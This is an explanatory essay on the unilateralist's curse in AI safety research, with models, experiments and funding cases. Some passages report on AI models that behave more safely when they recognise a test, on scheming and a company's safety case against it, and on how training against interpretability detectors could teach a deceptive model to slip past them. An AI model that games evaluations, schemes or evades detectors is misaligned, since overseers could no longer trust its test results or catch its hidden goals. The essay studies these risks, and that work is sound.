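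The essay recommends more work on policy because enforced rules would slow every company. Its argument is therefore strongest against expensive safeguards that companies can ignore, and it is weak against cheap ones that everybody wants.

### Postponing a failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure will make that failure worse.

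This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a failure now would do 1 unit of damage and a later one would do 10. A measure that postpones the failure is then harmful unless it also has a better than 90% chance of preventing it altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and because preventing damage takes more precision than causing it. They present the argument as a puzzle and discuss several ways out, such as limiting the damage when a failure comes. If the extra time lets people reduce the damage of a later failure from 10 units to less than 1, postponing it helps.

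### Models that recognize a test

The worked example depends on people believing an overstated safety result. This could easily happen, because tests miss many problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models, and putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. A company can also raise its score on some safety benchmarks just by training a more capable model.

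Models may also behave better when they notice that someone is testing them. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by Aranguri and Bloom with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a follow-up by other researchers, Aranguri and Bloom ran models on about 19 benchmarks, many of them made up of harmful requests, and had another language model check whether the written reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. It did in about 3% to 6% of runs, and in those runs the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

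The effect on a model's overall score is much smaller. Even if 6% of runs mention a test and this raises refusals in those runs by 18 points, the overall refusal rate rises by only about 1 point. The true effect could be even smaller, because an obviously harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. The follow-up controlled for this by comparing runs on the same question. It found that the difference in refusals varied a great deal during training, though reinforcement learning seemed to increase it.

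Other experiments give mixed results on whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites one study that found little effect on benchmark results, and reports that Aranguri and Bloom found that noticing a test caused the model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

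The bias can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its boundaries.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and even the rate of mentions is hard to measure. Heidari and colleagues had a language model score the same answers on two scales. For the fully trained Olmo models, it found signs of test awareness in about 3% to 6% of answers when it used a 0-to-3 scale and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, but in well over half when it used a 0-to-100 scale.

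### When a safety result needs revising

Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and the models took fewer covert actions in tests. But as Heidari and colleagues explain, further experiments found that thinking about being tested itself reduces covert actions. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from models noticing the test.

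A safety claim can also be wrong when the tests behind it are accurate. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of the model's own situation, and tests had not found both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

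The reviewers challenged the first step. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had hidden anything. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of over $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and the second falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, so an AI system might not need exceptional stealth to do great damage. The review shows that DeepMind's tests supported a narrower conclusion than the one DeepMind drew, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme.

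The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had relied on this argument when it decided to deploy the model. More generally, researchers have good evidence that safety tests can mislead, but much less evidence about how much a misleading result changes what companies do.

### Reporting an imperfect method

Withholding an imperfect method can do harm too. In the worked example, suppose competition would have pushed the chance of deployment to 60% whatever the researchers said. The total risk would then be 6% without the method and 3.6% with it. Keeping the method private would also prevent others from finding its faults or improving it.

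Researchers can often do better by publishing the method with a more accurate claim. In the example, that means reporting the remaining 6% danger as prominently as the improvement. A commenter on the risk compensation essay suggested telling people when a project has reduced risk by less than they believe. The essay similarly recommends using evaluations to correct developers who underestimate the danger.

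A safety claim should also specify what it covers. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument wanted to know whether the "model" included its tools and safeguards, who would use it and for what, and how long the claim would stay valid. They also asked developers to state what observed behaviour would overturn the claim. These details make it harder to treat a result about one version of a chatbot as evidence about a later version with access to a company's software.

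When a model might recognize a test, researchers can report how often its answers mention being tested and how they measured this. They can also compare its answers to the same question with and without such remarks, and repeat the test while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. A low rate of remarks is not enough to validate the results. Deckenbach and colleagues, as described by Heidari and colleagues, found that training models on documents about the design of safety tests made them score better, though the models never mentioned a test. Researchers who publish their test designs in full may therefore need to keep those documents out of future training data.

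Outside review helps because AI companies define and run many of the tests that are supposed to restrain them, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out. An outside evaluator can also refuse to reach a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention one that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had so often said it was being tested.

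## What is the unilateralist's curse, and does careful reasoning remove it?

A researcher can weigh these harms carefully and still misjudge a project. The danger is greater when several people could each carry out the same project, because it goes ahead if any one of them wrongly decides that it would help. Suppose five teams independently find a way to disable the safeguards on a widely used AI model, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Even if four teams correctly decide not to publish, the method will become public if the fifth misjudges the harm and publishes it.

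In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one member of a group can bring about or block something that affects everyone. They call these unilateralist situations, and the curse arises when each well-meaning member follows only their own judgement. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one, who wants to do good as much as his colleagues do, disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

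Historical examples are less clear-cut. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but they may never have considered it. If so, the disaster came from one man's bad judgement and would have been no less likely in a smaller group. The hydrogen bomb fits the curse better. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. But the governments also had selfish reasons for secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence that publication was bad for the world.

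### How the risk grows with the group

In the model, N people each estimate the true value, V, of the same initiative. V is positive if the initiative would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive, and the initiative happens if at least one person acts.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. A person holds back when V plus their error is below zero, which has probability F(−V). All N people hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody acts is

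1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V is −1, each person holds back with probability F(1), or about 84%. The table shows what happens as the group grows.

| Number of people | Chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an initiative worth −2 goes ahead | Chance that nobody carries out an initiative worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
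| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | almost zero |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | almost zero |

Everyone in this model is unselfish and is as likely to underestimate the initiative's value as to overestimate it, but only the overestimates change what happens.

Moderately harmful initiatives do the most damage on average. With five people, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time, for an average loss of 0.42. One worth −2 does more damage if it goes ahead, but its average loss is only 0.22, because all five people usually recognize it as bad. The average loss is largest, at about 0.58, for an initiative worth close to −1.

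The last column of the table shows the benefit of letting anyone act. A group of four almost never misses a good opportunity, while one person working alone misses 16% of those worth +1. If nearly every initiative a group considers is good, the harm from the curse may be smaller than this benefit.

The figures also assume errors are independent, but researchers who share a mistaken assumption will tend to make the same error. Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse is milder when people can undo an initiative. Even then, they may notice the damage late, spend resources repairing it, or end up in a wasteful struggle with whoever wanted the initiative.

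### Auctions and majorities

Economists had already studied a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. Suppose an oil lease is worth $10 million to whichever company buys it, and five companies estimate its value with errors that have a standard deviation of $3 million. The highest estimate will average about $13.5 million. If every company bids its estimate, the winner will nearly always overpay.

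In both the unilateralist's curse and the winner's curse, the most optimistic person determines the outcome. But the winning bidder usually bears the loss from a mistake, while a harmful initiative can hurt everyone. The optimizer's curse is similar, but it involves one person assessing many projects rather than many people assessing one.

Consulting more people usually improves a decision, but it does harm when one favorable opinion is enough for the group to act, as in the unilateralist's curse. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If five people judge an initiative whose true value is −1, a majority would wrongly approve it only 3% of the time, but at least one of them would approve it 58% of the time.

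### When anyone can block a good initiative

The curse works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's agreement. If five people must all approve a project worth +1, and each refuses when their estimate is negative, at least one will refuse 58% of the time. The most pessimistic person decides the outcome, so good initiatives fail too often. A safety agreement that takes effect only if every AI company signs it would have this weakness.

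Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but he had to stay because one giantess refused. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. In 2011, the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Vetoes often reflect national interests, so they are an imperfect example, but some may come from honest disagreement about what would do the most good.

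The remedy is also reversed when each person could block a good project rather than start a harmful one. Each should then be slower to object, instead of slower to act alone.

### Judging the decisive case

In the model, a person's choice matters only if nobody else is going to act. If another team will publish anyway, the method comes out whatever this team does. Each team should therefore estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that every other team has considered the question and decided against it. Those decisions would be evidence that publishing does harm, and the team can take them into account without speaking to the others.

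Sensible bidders similarly ask what a lease is likely to be worth if their bid wins, and then bid less than their first estimate. Economists call this bid shading.

The size of the adjustment depends on how good such initiatives usually are. Suppose their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors have the same spread. Everyone agrees to act only if their estimate is above some threshold T. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an early version of the paper, look for the threshold that gives the group the best result on average. In an equivalent form, they choose T to make this as large as possible:

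average value = ∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)ᴺ] dV

P(V) measures how common initiatives of value V are, and the term in square brackets is the chance that somebody acts. The best threshold is about 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

With two people, someone whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should be indifferent between acting and not acting. The prior and the estimate are equally reliable here, so the correction for the optimizer's curse shrinks the estimate halfway toward the prior, giving an expected value of 0.27. This correction can't remove the unilateralist's curse, because half of a positive number is still positive. But the person's decision matters only if the other person doesn't act, which means the other person's estimate was below 0.54. Taking this into account lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero, so people should act only if their estimate is higher than 0.54.

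If four people use a threshold of 1, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%. But they also miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time instead of almost never. The next table gives the average result over all the initiatives they might face.

| How the decision is made | Average value |
|---|---|
| One person acts on any positive estimate | 0.28 |
| Any of four people acts on any positive estimate | 0.23 |
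| Any of four people acts on an estimate above 1 | 0.33 |
| Four people pool their estimates before deciding | 0.36 |
| Someone knows the true value | 0.40 |

Four people who each act on their own estimate do worse than one person alone, even though together they have four times as much evidence. If each of them instead decides on the assumption that their own choice will determine the outcome, the group does better than one person and comes most of the way to what it could achieve by pooling estimates.

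People need to know how many others face the same choice to use this method. When two people use the threshold of 0.54, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead about 12% of the time. If ten people face the choice and each thinks there are only two, it goes ahead 47% of the time.

It also requires knowing how the others decide. If the other three people in a group of four act on any positive estimate, their inaction means all three had negative estimates. The fourth person should then act only on an estimate above about 2.5. But this caution will often achieve little, because one of the other three will probably carry out a harmful initiative anyway.

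Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do these calculations, because they only roughly resemble ideal reasoners and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number that people can compare. A researcher who can't calculate a threshold can still learn from the model that it should rise with the number of people able to act, and substantially so even for a small group.

### What happens if everyone reasons this way

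This reasoning can lead a researcher in circles. A researcher who thinks a paper would do good may reason that if nobody else will write it, the others must think it harmful, and so decide not to write it either. But the others could follow the same reasoning and stay silent whatever they think of the paper. Their silence would then not be evidence that the paper is harmful, and the researcher should write it after all.

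*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online essay, resolves this with a model that Feddersen and Pesendorfer developed for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Suppose 15 people can each write the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful for the world. Each person has a favorable or unfavorable impression of it, which is right 75% of the time. The paper comes out if at least one person writes it. Publishing a harmful paper is as bad as failing to publish a good one.

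The aim is to find an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which nobody could improve the expected result by changing only their own choice. Having everyone follow their impressions is not an equilibrium, because someone with a favorable impression would do better to stay silent. That impression alone makes the odds three to one that the paper is good. But the person's choice is decisive only when the other 14 people all had unfavorable impressions, each of which divides the odds by three. The odds are then 3 × (1/3)¹⁴, or about 1 to 1.6 million.

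If everyone always stays silent, the decisive case tells nobody anything, and a person with a favorable impression should write. So the answer must lie in between. Suppose people with unfavorable impressions stay silent, and people with favorable ones write with probability a. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75a if the paper is good and 1 − 0.25a if it is harmful. Someone with a favorable impression will be willing to write on some occasions and not others only if both choices are equally good. That happens when the odds in the decisive case are even:

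3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]¹⁴ = 1

The fraction in square brackets must therefore be (1/3)^(1/14), or about 0.925, so a is about 0.145. A person with a favorable impression should write the paper roughly 15% of the time.

In practice, impressions differ in strength, so if only the most confident 15% or so of people with favorable impressions published, the result could be similar to having them choose at random whether to publish.

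| Rule for 15 people | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper never comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Everyone follows the equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| A majority vote decides | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the chance that a harmful paper gets published, but that chance is still 43%, which is very high. Good and harmful papers are equally common, so the 15 people make the wrong decision about 30% of the time overall, compared with 25% for any one of them deciding alone.

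The essay's title is right in one respect, because careful reasoning keeps the risk of a harmful paper from rising much with group size. If everyone follows their own impression, a harmful paper becomes almost certain to come out as the group grows. In equilibrium, where each person allows for how the others will decide, people become more reluctant to publish as the group grows, and the chance stays between 42% and 44% for any group of two or more. However, larger groups lose more good papers, with the share lost rising from 6% for two people and approaching 19% for very many.

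These limits depend strongly on the assumptions. If impressions are right 90% of the time, a very large group publishes 24% of harmful papers and loses 8% of good ones. If impressions are right 75% of the time but publishing a harmful paper is twice as bad as losing a good one, the group publishes 18% of harmful papers and loses 54% of good ones. With the same 75% accuracy, if publishing a harmful paper is more than three times as bad, nobody should publish based on their own impression, even if they are the only one who can. So when papers carry a small chance of enormous harm, researchers who act separately may never publish the good ones.

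Careful reasoning works better in the bell-curve model, where four people do clearly better than one. People in that model can choose to act only on a very high estimate, which under a bell curve is strong evidence that the initiative is good. In the model with 15 people, every favorable impression is equally strong, so nobody has especially good grounds for acting. Real researchers are probably somewhere in between. They can tell a strong case from a weak one, but someone far more enthusiastic than all their colleagues may just have made a large mistake.

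In both versions, the underlying problem remains that each person has to guess what the others know. In the model, a majority vote among 15 people is wrong only 1.7% of the time because it uses all 15 impressions.

### How people behave in experiments

A jury that must be unanimous to convict is also a unilateralist situation, since any juror can prevent a conviction alone. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with evidence of innocence who considers that case may reasonably join them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that if jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. A larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

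In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people do reason like this. They put volunteers in groups of three or six that needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to convict an imaginary defendant, who was equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In the unanimous groups, 48 participants at the California Institute of Technology each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Each earned 50 cents when their group decided correctly and 5 cents when it didn't, so everyone in a group wanted the same result.

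Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to carrying out a harmful initiative, because one mistaken person is enough to cause either. Holding back corresponds to voting to convict despite a clue that the defendant is innocent. In equilibrium, people with such a clue would vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The participants did so 36% and 48% of the time.

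| Group size | Guilty defendants acquitted if everyone followed their clue | Acquitted in the experiment | Acquitted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 73% | 48% |

The groups of three came close to the equilibrium. The groups of six rightly held back more than the groups of three, but not nearly enough. The 73% figure comes from only 26 decisions, so it is imprecise.

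The participants also made a mistake that the theory leaves out. People with a clue pointing to guilt should always have voted to convict, but they voted to acquit 5% of the time in groups of three and 10% of the time in groups of six. If six people each have an independent 10% chance of acting against their own evidence, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will. Careless decisions, like overoptimistic ones, are therefore more dangerous when any member of a group can act alone.

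*Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) added new experiments with UCLA students, bringing the total to 222 participants. The clues were now right about 67% of the time. Some groups stayed together for 30 decisions instead of changing each round, which might have let them learn to coordinate. When these groups voted simultaneously, people whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict 35% of the time in groups of three and 52% in groups of six, almost the same as before. Working together repeatedly had not closed the gap in the larger groups.

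In other sessions, people voted one after another and could see the earlier votes. In groups of six that changed each round, people with a clue of innocence voted to convict 62% of the time when everyone before them had voted to convict, close to the equilibrium figure of 66%. In groups that stayed together, they did so 50% of the time. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the differences between their experiments were statistically significant.

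### How oil companies allow for the winner's curse

Companies with a lot of money at stake seem to do better. Between 1954 and 1970, the US government auctioned the right to drill for oil and gas in areas off Texas and Louisiana. Companies could pay for seismic surveys but couldn't drill before the auction, and they often interpreted the surveys very differently. They submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder usually won and paid its bid.

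In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) compared the bids with the value of the oil and gas that each area later produced. They focused on the 12 companies and groups of companies that bid most often. These bidders offered less than they expected an area to be worth, and bid less aggressively when there was more competition. In 1982 dollars, the average winning bid was $6.2 million, and the average area earned $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties.

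The companies could have profited without reasoning correctly, so Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which bidders ignore the fact that winning suggests their estimate was too high. The data did not fit this model. In areas with more than six likely large bidders, the bids were consistent with equilibrium. In areas with fewer, the companies bid too much because they overestimated what the areas were worth. Experienced bidders had largely learned to allow for the winner's curse, but they could still start out too optimistic about an area's value.

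### Would AI safety researchers do as well?

The companies had advantages that safety researchers lack. Each of the 12 bid on more than 150 areas, and a winner could find out by drilling whether it had overpaid, and bore the loss itself if it had. The companies also employed scouts to watch which rivals were surveying the same waters. A researcher may face only a few such decisions in a career, and may neither suffer the harm a publication causes nor learn about it.

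In some ways the jury experiments are a better comparison, because the participants wanted the same result and were not experts in the problem. But they knew exactly how many people were in their group and how likely each person was to be right. A researcher has to guess both, and often can't tell whether others have rejected an idea or never thought of it. If they never thought of it, their silence isn't evidence of whether the idea is dangerous. Researchers also get credit for publishing, which gives them a reason to act that the participants didn't have.

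The experiments show that people without special training can allow for the decisive case to some extent. They also suggest that people adjust too little as the group grows, which would matter in AI safety if dozens of people could publish the same method. But nobody in these studies was deciding whether to release something dangerous, so we can't infer from them how often researchers act alone when they shouldn't.

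### When institutions do the reasoning

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often keeps the curse under control without anyone reasoning about it. For example, one city seems very unlikely to start a project to cool the planet over the world's objections. Governments have long experience negotiating about shared problems such as pollution, and negotiators exchange information and estimates.

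He also describes a researcher whose computer program finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of testing exist largely to catch such problems. This holds even though many other people are searching for drugs in the same way, which might make the situation seem unilateralist. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but a market economy benefits from people who try ideas that nearly everyone else thinks are worthless.

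In the drug example, later testers can still stop a mistake, so one person's approval doesn't settle the outcome. The example supports building such checks, but it is little reassurance where they don't exist. A failed business mostly costs its founders and investors money, whereas a failed safety project can harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Researchers who studied flu viruses by making them more dangerous relied on the usual scientific reviews, which weren't designed for the small chance of a catastrophe. Estimates of rare dangers also depend heavily on theory, so people disagree more and the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth. In the 1920s, governments were poorly equipped to regulate pollution, and nothing stopped companies from adding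 lead to gasoline.

He named future AI as an example of all three. Governments and companies have added some controls since 2016, but a safety researcher can still post a dangerous method online in an afternoon, without first going through anything like a drug trial.

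## When does a research decision fall under the curse?

Few research decisions are as risky as posting a dangerous method online. Most do little damage before someone else has a chance to object. The assumptions of the model suggest five questions for telling the cases apart:

- Can one person or team do it without anyone else's agreement?
- Would it affect people everywhere, whatever they think of it?
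- Have other people considered doing it and decided against it?
- Did those people make up their minds at least partly independently?
- Would it be hard to undo?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the curse doesn't apply. The other three affect how strongly it applies and how much a researcher can learn from other people's decisions.

### From choosing a topic to founding a company

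The table gives typical answers to three of the questions. The other two depend on the particular project.

| Decision | Can one team do it alone? | Does it affect everyone? | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Running a private experiment | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Publishing a finding | Yes | If others can misuse it | No |
| Releasing a tool | Yes | If many people use or misuse it | Only if it runs on the team's own servers |
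| Founding a company | Only with investors and staff | If it changes what rivals do | Partly |

Choosing a topic and exploring it privately usually fall outside the curse. A researcher can drop a bad topic, and colleagues have months to argue against it. Private experiments also usually fall outside it, unless the experiment itself is dangerous. By the time the scientists in the HIV example discussed publication, they had already made an airborne virus that could escape. An experimental AI agent with open internet access might carry a similar risk. A private discovery also adds one more person who could later publish it.

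It helps to judge each step of a project separately. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. One laboratory could release an altered insect, and another could publish instructions for making one. Either step could be a unilateralist act, but studying the insects in a sealed room is much less likely to be one.

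Founding a company fits the model less well. The model assumes an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. This is roughly true of leaking a secret, but a careful founder and a reckless one will build very different companies. Someone else's decision not to start an AI company is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular founder should. Investors and employees also have to agree, although a founder can keep asking until somebody does. If the company sets off a race, the race will continue even if the company later closes.

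The answers also depend on how people describe the decision, which Linchuan Zhang discusses in *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse* (2020). Five teams may face the decision to publish a particular way around a model's safeguards, but hundreds face the broader decision to publish research on safeguards, and most of their papers are harmless. A group can also reverse the problem by changing its rules. For example, if three reviewers must all approve every paper, any one of them can block it.

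*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas. It also argues that people already understand the dangers in areas that need caution, such as weapons technology, so anyone urging restraint should point to a specific harm. The five questions support the first claim, since most research decisions fail at least one of the first two questions. The claim that people already understand the dangers fits nuclear weapons better than AI safety, where Christiano and Habryka disagreed, even after ChatGPT's release, about how much it had sped up AI.

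### When colleagues share a mistake

With independent errors, five people have a 58% chance of carrying out an initiative worth −1. Safety researchers often read the same papers and learn from the same people, so their errors will overlap. Suppose half the variance of each person's error comes from a shared source and half is their own, which gives any two people's errors a correlation of 0.5. If z is the shared part, measured in standard deviations, each person holds back with probability Φ(√2 − z). The chance that somebody acts is found by averaging over the possible values of z:

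1 − ∫ φ(z) · Φ(√2 − z)⁵ dz ≈ 41%

The curse is weaker because the most optimistic person is now less of an outlier. But a majority vote also becomes less reliable.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one of five people acts | Chance that a majority of the five approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

At a correlation of 1, the five people are in effect one person, and consulting the other four achieves nothing.

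The same problem limits what a researcher can learn by asking around. If N people are equally reliable and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, asking five of them is as informative as asking about 1.7 people with independent errors, and asking a hundred is as informative as asking 1.98. The total stays below two however many colleagues the researcher asks. Adding one equally reliable outsider with independent errors to the original five would therefore help more than adding another 95 colleagues.

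The page for *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives a more extreme example, in which 90% of people get their opinion on a topic from the same guru. Counting them as separate judges would count one opinion many times. In a close-knit field, a shared mistake may be a bigger worry than one unusually optimistic member. Nobody has measured how strongly safety researchers' errors are correlated, so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration.

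### Untried ideas and rejected ones

The same project can look good or bad depending on whether other people have considered it. Suppose project values follow the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher estimates a project's value at 1. Allowing for error in the estimate reduces the expected value to 0.5. If four other people independently considered the project and all had negative estimates, the expected value falls to about −0.54, but it stays at 0.5 if the idea never occurred to them.

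Usually the researcher knows only that nobody has done the project. If the other four had considered it and would have acted on any positive estimate, there is a 6% chance that all of them would have passed up a project that looks this good to the researcher. So if it was equally likely beforehand that all four had considered it or that none had, the fact that nobody has acted makes it about 94% likely that none had. This is why an obvious gap in a field can be a good opportunity.

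People also leave good projects undone because they are busy or can't get funding. The researcher then can't be as sure that the idea is new, but a refusal is also weaker evidence that the project is harmful. A rejection with a stated reason is much better evidence than silence. Such rejections can also come from people who could never have done the project, since some of them will have avoided learning how because they thought it was dangerous.

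When circumstances change, other researchers' earlier decisions against a project can become weaker evidence against it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make an enormous explosion possible. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. He told nobody because he thought the discovery threatened humanity, and Bostrom and colleagues think others may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and he told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. The others' silence in peacetime was poor evidence about what to do in a war. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so his new reason for acting was partly mistaken.

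The curse can also apply to the first person to think of an idea. Others may have the same idea later and see a problem with it, but if the first person has already released it irreversibly, the others can no longer choose to withhold it.

### A rejected proposal and several funders

A researcher who needs money must convince a funder, but this check on acting alone weakens as the number of funders grows, because only one of them has to overestimate the project. If five funders independently judge a project worth −1, the risk that it goes ahead is 58%, the same as with five researchers who can each act alone. A comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes the same point and adds that the risk probably varies with the field and the type of project.

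The examples in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) come mostly from evaluating applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. One application had endorsements and fashionable language, but the evaluators couldn't see how the work differed from capabilities research. Another funder had rejected a different applicant because it seriously doubted the applicant's competence in a sensitive field. Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for projects because they could act faster than the fund and were confident it would approve them. The fund had already rejected several of those projects.

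A new funder often can't tell whether others rejected a proposal for good reasons, rejected it for bad ones, or never saw it. Funders seldom publish their reasons, partly because those reasons can include private information about the applicant. They also don't want one subjective judgement to turn everyone else against a project. Zhang says most rejected proposals were turned down because they didn't seem worth the money, so a rejection is usually weak evidence that a project would do harm.

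Caution has downsides here too. Zhang was investigating minor concerns about one applicant when another funder went ahead, apparently without the same checks, and the concerns came to nothing. Zhang also thinks closely coordinated funders may be more likely to make the same mistakes, so a network of independent funders should miss fewer unusual but excellent projects.

A reply from Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, argued that the importance of screening projects depends on the range of their results. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does a net 600 units of good. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm. The reply's author suspected that the best projects do much more good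 than the worst do harm. That may be right for most grants, but it is less safe to assume for projects that publish dangerous information.

### Should developers train models with interpretability tools?

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply the five questions. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns in training. Developers now mostly train a model, test it, and adjust the training if they find a problem. Goodfire wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose which lessons to keep. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. With the right tools, developers could keep the arithmetic and discard the style. The same approach might let them discard dangerous lessons that nobody had noticed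 in the data.

Critics worry that training a model to avoid whatever a detector flags would spoil interpretability as an independent check, because the model may learn to do the same thing in a way the detector misses. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model and a detector catches 90% of those, so 1% of runs produce one that gets through. Training with the detector might cut the share of deceptive models to 2%. But if the detector then caught only 30% of them, 1.4% of runs would produce one that gets through, while a company that still trusted the 90% figure would think it was 0.2%. In this example, training with the detector makes the company safer only if the detector still catches more than half of the remaining deceptive models.

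Goodfire accepts a "real tension" here and suggests using tools that need little compute in training and keeping different, more thorough ones for testing. This would work less well if all the tools relied on the same assumption about how models store information, as the most successful ones so far do. The company also reports that it used a detector to train a model to make fewer false statements. The detector examined a frozen copy of the model, which training couldn't alter, and it could still spot the trained model's false statements afterwards. This is good evidence that training doesn't always ruin a detector, but weaker evidence about a model that can deliberately hide its reasoning.

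Goodfire's private experiments don't meet the conditions for the curse, because they affect few people and the company can stop them. Publishing a method is harder to undo, but the method does little harm until a developer adopts it, because it makes a detector unreliable only for models trained with the method. Goodfire says the method's safeguards would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model, and this testing would be a useful check if developers insisted on it. If several developers could each adopt the method without testing, the most optimistic one would decide whether it was used, and many people might then depend on a model that nobody could check properly.

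The condition this case most clearly meets is that other people have considered the idea and objected. Researchers had repeatedly warned against training on the output of interpretability tools. But many of them were repeating the same argument, so their objections provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The researchers also formed their views before seeing Goodfire's experiment. Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic, which the model leaves out because it assumes purely altruistic actors.

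### Do AI agents let more people act alone?

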